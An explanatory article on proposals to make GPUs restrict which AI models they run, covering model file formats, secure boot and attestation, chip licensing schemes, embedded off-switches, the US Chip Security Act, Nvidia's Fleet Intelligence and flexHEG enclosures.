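# Hardware that restricts which AI models a chip will run

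## What a chip sees when it runs a model

Hardware restrictions on AI models are proposals under which a chip would run a model, or run at all, only after its own firmware or circuits had checked for permission. A model here means an architecture together with its weights, the numbers that training produces. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI. The proposals usually concern Nvidia's GPUs because Nvidia leads the market. Some would make the chip depend on a license that expires, while others would check the model against a list of approved or forbidden models. No mainstream GPU appears to check model weights today.

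The case for checking models starts from open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers, follow a suspicious user over many turns of conversation, and close the account. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model without this monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. An online forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, argues that GPUs are scarce enough that a safety rule could still be applied through them after a model is published. Much of the policy literature addresses other problems. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mainly concerns chips that smugglers divert to China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*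 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the few developers who train the largest models. Hardware designed for either purpose need not restrict which downloaded models a chip runs.

### From the downloaded file to the first word

Suppose a user downloads a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, in GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal machines. According to the specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, the file starts with a short header that contains a version number and a count of the tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. The metadata comes next, with a mandatory field for the architecture and an optional text field for the model's name. Then a list gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The weights come last, and the specification describes them as "arbitrary binary data". A short script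 can change the model's name to anything without changing the model's output.

Safetensors, the other widespread format, has much the same layout. A file starts with the size of its header, then the header with each tensor's type, shape and position, then the data. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page adds that the format permits only numerical data and no executable content, so loading a file cannot run code on the machine. This is good for security, but it also means that a system that checks program signatures has nothing to check in a file of weights.

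The runtime is the application that reads the file. It picks the code that matches the architecture and splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with an ID number). It asks the driver, the software through which applications use the GPU, for space in the GPU's memory, then has the tensors copied there. The tensor names stay in the runtime, so the GPU receives only bytes at certain addresses.

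Next the GPU needs instructions, which come as kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. Nvidia's *The CUDA Driver API* explains that the application loads kernels explicitly and launches them through calls to the driver. Kernels arrive either as machine code or as PTX, an intermediate language that the driver translates for the particular GPU. Each launch specifies a kernel and supplies memory addresses and sizes. Developers routinely write and compile their own kernels, and they don't need a signature from Nvidia to run them.

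On Nvidia GPUs, the management processor's firmware, the low-level code it runs, sets up the conditions under which a model runs but does not ordinarily handle the weights. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* describes this GPU System Processor as a small processor that takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver. It is used by default on every Nvidia GPU since the Turing generation of 2018 and runs firmware files that ship with the driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100, a data-center GPU, works inside and describes this processor as the control plane. Separate copy engines move the bulk data.

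The arithmetic happens in what Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calls streaming multiprocessors, which sit beside a cache and a much larger high-bandwidth memory. They fetch weights from memory and multiply them with the numbers that represent the text so far. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the basic operation as

C = αAB + βC

where A and B are the input matrices, α and β are single numbers, and C is an existing matrix that the result overwrites. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite workload analyses in which over 90% of a language model's floating-point operations involve this kind of multiplication. After the last layer the GPU holds one score for every token in the vocabulary. The runtime picks a token from those scores and turns it back into text, and the user has the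 first word, or part of one. The whole pass then repeats for the next token.

The GPU doesn't need the model's name, publisher or terms of use at any point along this path. Weather simulations also multiply matrices, so that operation alone doesn't show that a chip is running an AI model. A fine-tuned copy of a model (one that somebody has trained further) produces the same sequence of operations as the original, on arrays of the same shapes but with different values. A suitable program might infer the model from those shapes and values, but someone would have to build it and give it access to them, and current GPUs contain no such program.

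### Memory and speed

Two formulas determine which models a given chip can run usefully. The space that the weights take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on each H100 that Gu and colleagues tested. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the model takes up 35 GB and fits easily. The formula gives a minimum, because the runtime also keeps intermediate results for the conversation in memory, and quantized files include extra numbers for rescaling the weights.

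For speed, the limit on one user's output is

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An ordinary model uses every weight to produce each token. The cache is far too small to hold the weights, so the chip must move all 35 GB from memory to the multiprocessors for each token. At a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s this takes 35 milliseconds, which allows at most about 29 tokens a second. The 16-bit version would be limited to about 7, if it fit in memory. Real speeds are lower, though techniques that produce several tokens in one pass can exceed these limits.

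A busy server can read the weights once to serve many users at the same time. As a rough guideline for its A100 GPU, Nvidia recommends batches of more than 128 inputs so that memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Someone running a downloaded model alone has a batch of one, so bandwidth usually matters more to them than the chip's advertised arithmetic speed.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the memory formula uses the total number of parameters, while the speed formula uses only the active parameters, those used for each token. Such a model divides parts of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory, but the GPU reads only the selected ones. At 4 bits, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token would occupy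 50 GB, and the GPU would read about 5 GB per token. The same 1,000 GB/s would therefore allow up to 200 tokens a second.

### The security terms

A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash. This sensitivity can be a drawback for recognizing a model's weights, because a copy that differs from the original only in the rounding of a single number has a new hash.

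A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that this signer approved exactly this file. If a chip holds the public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, the owner cannot replace it with their own key to approve files themselves.

Secure boot uses signatures to check the code that starts a device. Each stage verifies the next before handing over control, beginning with code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. According to Gu and colleagues, this permanent code on the H100 authenticates the firmware of a security processor. That processor verifies the first piece of management firmware, which then loads and verifies the main piece. Modified firmware fails the check and does not run.

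Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Rollback protection keeps it from running by storing a version number that can only go up and rejecting any firmware with a lower one. The stored number has to survive a loss of power and resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues discuss components that store such numbers, called monotonic counters, mainly as a way to keep track of licenses. One option they describe is to burn tiny fuses on the chip one after another, since a burned fuse is hard to restore.

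Attestation lets a device prove remotely what it is and what code it has loaded. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU that supports this. The GPU derives another key from that secret and from measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign a report. An H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia. This all happens before the user sets the GPU to accept confidential work, so the report covers the device's state but not the model weights loaded afterwards.

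A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version used on a recent generation of Nvidia GPUs. The hardware encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host system never holds, and the protection extends over the link to the GPU. This is meant to let a customer use a cloud company's machine without trusting the company. The GPU can also verify that nobody has altered a command on its way from the processor, but the key for that check comes from the customer's own session, so commands from any model can pass. The encryption also hides the weights from the cloud company, which makes it harder for the company to check what its customers run.

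### Permission for what?

Discussions of these ideas often conflate permission to use the chip, permission to do a kind of work, and permission to run one particular model. These require very different information.

A chip can check whether it is allowed to run at all without any information about the work. It needs only a valid license and a way to tell when the license has run out. O'Gara and colleagues describe these device licenses as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. While the license lasts, the chip will run any software, including forbidden models. An authority could restrict models only indirectly, by withholding licenses from owners it distrusts.

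A chip that permits only certain classes of workload has to take some measurement to tell them apart. The classes might be AI and other computing, or training a model and running a finished one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that large-scale training could be recognized by the number of chips, steady use near peak capacity, and the pattern of communication between them. These signals are reasonable for a cluster of thousands of GPUs, but they are of little use for telling apart two models of the same size on one user's machine.

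To permit or refuse a particular model, the chip would have to match the bytes in its memory to an entry on a list. The closest thing in O'Gara and colleagues' scheme is detailed workload verification, which lets a developer prove facts about a model or its training data without revealing either. This suits developers who want to prove something, but an owner who doesn't can load the weights as unlabeled data. The GPU then has to distinguish the weights from game textures or simulation grids, which nobody proposes to sign. A rule about particular models therefore seems to need a workable rule about classes of workload first, unless the GPU refuses all unsigned data.

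A commenter on the forum post suggests that Nvidia's chips use the same technology that stops Apple's chips from running software without Apple's signature. That would restrict which programs run, which is easily confused with restricting which models they load. A runtime and its kernels could all carry valid signatures and still load any weights the user chose, just as an approved music player will play any recording. To restrict models, someone would have to write a check on the model into the signed program and keep every other program off the GPU.

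### Where a check could sit

| Layer | What reaches it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application (runtime) | The whole file, with names, metadata and weights | The user, who can change or replace it |
| Driver | Requests for memory, copies of data, kernels and launches | Nvidia writes it; the machine's administrator chooses the version |
| Firmware | Start-up and management commands, ordinarily not the weights | Nvidia signs it; the owner can install only what the device accepts |
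| Silicon | Bytes, addresses and instructions | The chip's designer, until manufacture fixes it |

A model is easiest to identify where the user has the most control. An application could read the model's name or hash the whole file, but a user who dislikes the check can switch to another application. The forum post would put the check in Nvidia's driver, which would require signed models, loading a model's tensors only if it had a safety certificate. Users can modify part of that driver. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel modules, which run inside the operating system, while the CUDA driver that applications call remains closed.

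The manufacturer has more control over firmware, because secure boot rejects altered versions. But the firmware would still need access to information it does not normally receive. Some GPUs can also run without their management firmware, and Nvidia documents a driver setting that turns it off. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much access a security processor would need. Counters of the chip's activity might be enough to classify workloads, or the processor might have to read the application's data in GPU memory, which would put the owner's secrets at greater risk. Changes to the silicon could provide that access, and flexHEG goes in this direction by adding a separate processor to monitor the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that substantial changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production.

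Many of the necessary features are already on the market. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have had signed firmware, attestation and a trusted execution environment since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. By December 2024, according to CNAS, related hardware was keeping unauthorized applications off iPhones, letting Google verify that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centers, and helping to detect cheating in video games. Nobody yet uses these features to govern AI workloads on a GPU. Monfared and colleagues report that the H100 has no built-in hardware oversight and no sealed log of its activity, and that someone with full control of the host machine can reset or forge its counters. The workload checks that O'Gara and colleagues discuss are still at the research stage. The forum post's author reports having built a proof of concept for checking individual models, using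 the trusted execution environment of AMD's server processors because Nvidia's CUDA is closed to outsiders.

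## Licenses that switch the whole chip on or off

Device licenses are the simplest restriction to build, because a chip can check one without examining the work it is doing. In January 2024, two think tank reports proposed that AI chips should stop working without an up-to-date license. *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for CNAS by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, gave a broad overview of on-chip mechanisms for managing national security risks from AI. A RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues gave a similarly broad overview of similar mechanisms. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, developed a specific version called offline licensing, which is simple enough that a firmware update might add it to chips already in use.

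The main aim was to enforce US export controls. A smuggled or stolen chip would stop working once its license ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. A regulator could also halt AI work more widely in an emergency by withholding new licenses.

### Offline licensing, step by step

The license is a small file containing one chip's ID, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs this file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and secure boot prevents the owner from changing it.

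Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is just under seven days of use. After secure boot, the chip goes through the following steps:

1. It looks for a license in its own memory. The device ID must match, the license number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must be valid.
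2. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If a license passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and then works normally.
4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chips don't need a network connection for any of these steps. Someone with chips on an isolated machine could collect the chips' IDs, email them to the regulator from another computer and carry the licenses back. The chips could also store several licenses in advance, so that work doesn't stop each time one runs out.

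Preventing reuse of a license is harder than checking its signature. If the chip kept its list of used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a license, restore the copy and use the same license again. Signing the list wouldn't help, since the restored copy would have a valid signature too. Petrie therefore prefers the kind of one-way fuse counter that rollback protection can use.

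Fuses are limited, though. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license takes one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime, so each would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Restarts use up licenses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off and then needs another license. Larger allowances would save fuses, but a chip that the regulator wanted to shut down could then run for longer.

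A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts. The regulator would sign a reply that is valid only for that request. This removes the need for a list of used licenses, but every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely follow the time a chip is in use and every AI chip can count them. A chip usually has several clocks, so comparing them could also expose tampering with the meter. The license has no calendar date, so the allowance does not shrink while the chip is off. An owner could also hoard unused licenses. To discourage this, the regulator could demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. But the design cannot recall a license once the chip has it, so a chip can keep running until it has used up its outstanding allowances.

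### Does the H100 have what this needs?

The design depends on three security features. For the H100, Petrie's evidence comes from a product brief by Nvidia.

| Feature | What it prevents | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Running altered firmware without the license check | The brief lists code authentication at start-up |
| Rollback protection | Going back to signed firmware from before the license check | The brief lists it |
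| Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot alter | Using a license twice | Petrie infers it, because rollback protection has to store a version number |

The evidence is weakest for the protected memory. According to the brief, a device called the CEC authenticates the firmware before the GPU can boot from it and also implements the rollback protection. So there must be some protected memory, but Petrie doesn't know how much is free. That memory might also belong to the CEC, in which case the GPU's own firmware would need a way to record licenses there. A unique device ID is less of a problem, since Nvidia already burns a unique key into each GPU that supports attestation.

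Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, and that deployment could be possible within a year. These are rough guesses, because the details of the chips' architecture are not public. The paper describes a design and does not report a working implementation.

Owners of chips already sold would have to install the new firmware and also raise the stored version number, since otherwise they could go back to the old firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that it could become a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives are reasonable for a cloud company that buys new GPUs every year, but they would do little to persuade someone who bought a used card and doesn't plan to buy another. Even on an updated chip, the firmware check would be vulnerable to physical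 attacks.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

With the firmware design, an attacker who disables one check or one meter can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential function only if it has recently received authorization.

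For example, a block could contain a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if the bit is 1. If the switch stops working, data no longer reaches its destination and the overall computation goes wrong.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip passes it to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce. The block then verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuitry and increases its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block disables the function it controls.

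A chip that needs its license renewed regularly stops by default when a renewal doesn't arrive, even if the chip is offline. Petrie argues that an off signal would be unreliable, since a smuggler could keep the chips offline and shielded in an unknown place.

An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, because thousands of others still interrupt the computation. To use the chip, the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they perform. Petrie would put the security circuits beside the essential ones to make such damage more likely. In the main design, the blocks also contain no secret keys for an attacker to extract.

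The blocks would take up little space. Most of each one is the circuit that verifies signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, Petrie rounds this to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This treats the share of transistors as the share of the chip's area. It doesn't cover power consumption, the circuits that carry nonces and licenses around the chip, or the cost of designing and auditing it.

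Each block needs a license for its own nonce, so renewing a million chips once a day, with 10,000 blocks in each, would take 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 every second. That seems feasible for a large computing service, but a regulator would need much more than a way to email a few files. A signature is only about 64 bytes, so the signatures to renew one chip would total less than a megabyte.

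Nobody can prepare a license until the block has generated its nonce, which prevents reuse and makes stockpiling difficult. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches one from 36 trillion earlier licenses is about 1 in 10²⁵. Nonces also limit offline operation, because the chip needs a two-way exchange after every restart. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that an owner has time to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a fallback.

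Using thousands of blocks removes the single point of failure in the chip's circuits, but the blocks can still share a weakness. If an attacker stole the authorizer's private key, every block that trusted it would accept the attacker's licenses. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests measures including secure backups, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. A chip could also mix several kinds of block, including some that don't rely on random numbers or cryptography, so that one flaw would not disable them all. Designers would still have to ensure that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks.

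Manufacturers can't add these circuits to finished chips, so the proposal applies only to future chips. It aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, but someone who wants to run a downloaded model may need only one.

### A commercial precedent

Chipmakers have already sold chip features under license. Intel introduced its On Demand program with a generation of Xeon server processors in 2023. Customers who bought some of these processors could later pay to activate accelerators, which are circuits for particular tasks such as encryption and compression. Software delivered a signed license to the processor, which authenticated the license and then switched on the accelerator.

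Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can build license checks into a mass-produced processor and run a system for issuing licenses. It is weaker evidence that a license could control an entire AI chip against its owner's wishes. An Intel customer who bought no license still had a working processor, without the extra accelerator. A chip built to Petrie's designs would be useless without a license, so its owner would have much more reason to attack the check.

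### The license contains nothing about the model

A licensed chip can still run a forbidden model. If the license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, running at up to 29 tokens a second, could produce about 17 million tokens before the license runs out.

Petrie says that a license application could include the owner's identity, the location and the intended use. But the regulator would have to trust the applicant about the intended use. The attestation in this design would show the firmware version and which licenses the chip had used, but not what model it ran.

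For licenses to restrict particular models, renewal would have to depend on evidence of what the chip had run. The chip would need to identify the weights it loads and keep a signed record that the owner can't edit. The regulator could then compare this record with a list of approved or forbidden models before renewing the license. Petrie expects that later firmware could add more detailed controls on usage. But on current Nvidia GPUs the management firmware does not ordinarily handle the weights, and Monfared and colleagues found no sealed log of activity on the H100. Most of the work would therefore be in identifying the model, and withholding the license would only be the penalty.

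This penalty would also come late, because an owner could run a forbidden model until the current license expired and lose only the next one. That loss would be serious for a cloud company with thousands of GPUs, but someone who wants a dangerous answer from one machine might need only an afternoon. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but would require more frequent renewals and, in the firmware design, more fuses.

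The other option is to withhold licenses from everyone. If a newly published model turned out to be extremely dangerous, a regulator could stop renewing licenses until it had decided what to do. This wouldn't require a way to identify the model, but it would also shut down every harmless use of the same chips. It seems suitable only for an emergency in which that is better than letting the model run.

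### The Chip Security Act

US legislation has concentrated on finding chips. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was planning a bill that would also have regulators stop unlicensed chips from working. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), it would call for rules for verifying where chips are and for preventing them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. An export license is normally a legal permission to ship a product, but the second rule would have made the chip's operation depend on one.

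The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors with Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, covers only the location of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version to the House's annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies send to foreign countries or transfer within them. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination such as China.

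The amendment defines this mechanism broadly. One option is a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds, for example, puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Other options are periodic on-site audits and statements from a reliable company that it can account for all of its chips. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version also made inspections just one option and left the choice to Commerce. The department might therefore carry out the Act without adding any new check to the chips.

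Huizenga's text covers chips and computers in several export-control categories, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and products with equivalent functions. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches, and anything not designed or marketed for data centers, such as consumer graphics cards. None of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. The definition in the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), listed export categories and their successors, with no exception for products made for uses other than data centers.

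The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring such a mechanism. It also tells Commerce to study further methods for preventing unauthorized use and allows it to require stronger mechanisms later. The bill clearly doesn't tell Commerce to introduce device licenses, but whether Commerce could use that power to do so is a question for lawyers.

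The Senate's version of the defense bill included the Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Act in the final package. Her sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act and two related chip bills. As of December 4, the negotiators had not published the final package, and Congress still had to pass it. As Eastland describes the Act, Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

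### Foster's next bill and the industry's objections

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cites an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Each processor would have to verify its license before going online. This is close to Petrie's idea, though the article gives no technical design and doesn't mention any check on models.

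The industry has objected even to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives warned that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups said it would help Chinese competitors.

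Even if Foster is right about tracking, Nvidia's private assurance would not show that licensing is practical. Reuters described preventing unlicensed booting as technically more complex than checking location. Petrie's estimate of a few months' work suggests that the difference may be modest on chips with the right security features, but Petrie did not have access to Nvidia's designs. A faulty license check would also do more harm than a faulty location check, because it can stop a customer's data center rather than just raise a false alarm.

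In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia says that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them. The company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers a single point to attack and reduce trust in American technology. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government special access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia also notes that GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

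Some of these arguments don't fit device licenses well. Nvidia mainly criticizes controls that let someone disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. A license can be public, with terms the buyer knows in advance, and in Petrie's firmware design nobody can send a command to turn off a particular chip. The concern about a single point of attack is stronger. Whoever holds the signing keys could cut off every licensed chip by refusing to renew, and Petrie's list of threats includes the theft and deletion of these keys. Requiring several parties to sign makes theft harder, but it also lets more parties block a renewal.

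### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since accepted more tracking, while keeping it separate from any power to disable chips. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in December 2025, lets data-center operators monitor and locate their GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that collects read-only data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration.

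The tool was originally optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to install it. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would also require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI to use the tool. Nvidia says more than 100,000 data-center GPUs are already covered, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations.

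Fleet Intelligence could provide some of the evidence a licensing system would need, such as a chip's identity, its location and how heavily its owner uses it. It also records memory bandwidth and traffic between GPUs, which might help distinguish training from other work. But these measurements do not identify the weights in memory, and Jacobs reports that the software cannot remotely disable a GPU or change its behavior.

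## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A rule about which models a chip may run requires hardware that can monitor the chip's work and stop it, which a license check does not. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed design for such hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors the chip and can apply rules to it. David Dalrymple developed the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version. It is the first part of a three-part report that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned. The lead author, James Petrie, also designed the licenses in the previous section.

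The main purpose of flexHEGs is to make international agreements on AI easier to trust. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train models above a certain size. Neither wants the other's inspectors to read its code, and they may not agree on a neutral inspector. A flexHEG could check the work inside its enclosure and release only a signed conclusion, such as that a training run stayed under the limit. Some owners might use it only to prove such claims, but its firmware could also block work that breaks a rule. Restricting which downloaded models a chip runs would require this blocking.

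### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor runs the checks. Ideally its design would be open source and simple enough for people who distrust the manufacturer to audit. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and circuits for encryption and signatures. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. Blackwell has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor would need about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

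The interlock is a component on the AI chip's main data path. In the full design, all data and instructions reach the chip through it, so the guarantee processor can inspect them and hold them back. This makes it harder for an owner to feed the processor false readings than if the processor only sat beside the chip. Engineers also don't need to know much about the chip's internals, which should make the design easier to adapt to new chips. For a rule about models, the main benefit is that the weights would have to pass through the interlock on their way to the GPU, although they would still arrive as unlabeled bytes.

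The interlock has to keep up with the data passing through it. An H100 moves about 3,000 GB/s to and from its main memory. It can exchange 900 GB/s with other GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connection and 128 GB/s with the rest of the machine over PCIe. An interlock closer to the processor can monitor more of its work but has to be much faster.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for a third party to add an interlock, because data centers can replace it and many cards already have encryption circuits. But a downloaded model loaded from a local disk reaches the GPU without passing through the network card, so the card would have to read the weights from GPU memory afterwards. Nvidia lets third-party devices read GPU memory, but a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify the readings, and Nvidia's current confidential computing mode blocks this access.

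### The secure enclosure

The enclosure can either reveal tampering or respond to it. A data center could reveal tampering with seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but that doing so on a large share of a data center's chips would be hard to hide. This approach works only if inspectors can visit, and it doesn't prevent an owner who no longer cares about getting caught from breaking the seal and using the chip.

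An enclosure that responds to tampering contains sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect an attack, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. It might do this by sending a surge of voltage through the chip or igniting a small amount of nanothermite, which burns very hot. The manufacturer could also spread antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, throughout the chip, but would have to design them in from the start. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the machine.

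Evidence of tampering may be enough to verify what a chip did in the past, but a rule that a chip must refuse certain models applies to its future behavior, so it needs the automatic response to tampering.

Heat is a difficulty for any enclosure, because a modern AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out the effect of a copper wall 2 cm thick on a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 mm²:

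temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (area × conductivity) = 700 × 0.02 ÷ (0.00082 × 401)

The chip would run a little over 42°C hotter than the room, or about 62°C in a 20°C room, which seems tolerable. Other designs pass air through metal foam or run cooling liquid through the wall.

Repairs may be a bigger problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. With one chip per enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit. An enclosure that holds many chips is quicker to design, but it will contain a faulty chip more often, and an attacker who opens it gets all of them. Petrie and Aarne believe the best existing enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that nation-states could probably do it.

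### What encryption would cost

Data that leaves an enclosure needs encryption, so that nobody can read or change it on the way to another one. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take:

share = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ the chip's operations per second

The estimate assumes AES-256 encryption, which applies 14 rounds of about 4 operations to each byte. It rounds this to 50 operations per byte and adds 25 to detect changes to the data, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers.

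| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.48% |

The paper's PCIe formula repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The paper's answer of about 0.5% is right for the actual PCIe bandwidth, so the repeated figure looks like a copying error.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. The chip reaches its peak rate on matrix multiplication, not encryption, which dedicated circuits would do more efficiently. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe. The 11% for main memory would matter only if the enclosure surrounded the processor alone, but the standard design encloses the memory too. So the overhead is probably a few percent at most. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required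 it.

### Four ways to add it

| Method | Time to deploy | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | 1–4 years to reach all leading chip designs | The chip designers | It can't reach chips that already exist |
| Retrofitted hardware | Shorter | Data-center operators and makers of parts such as network cards | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily |
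| Firmware | Shorter still | The manufacturer that signs the firmware | It relies on the chip's existing physical security |
| Software | Shortest | Mainly the operator | The owner can run different software |

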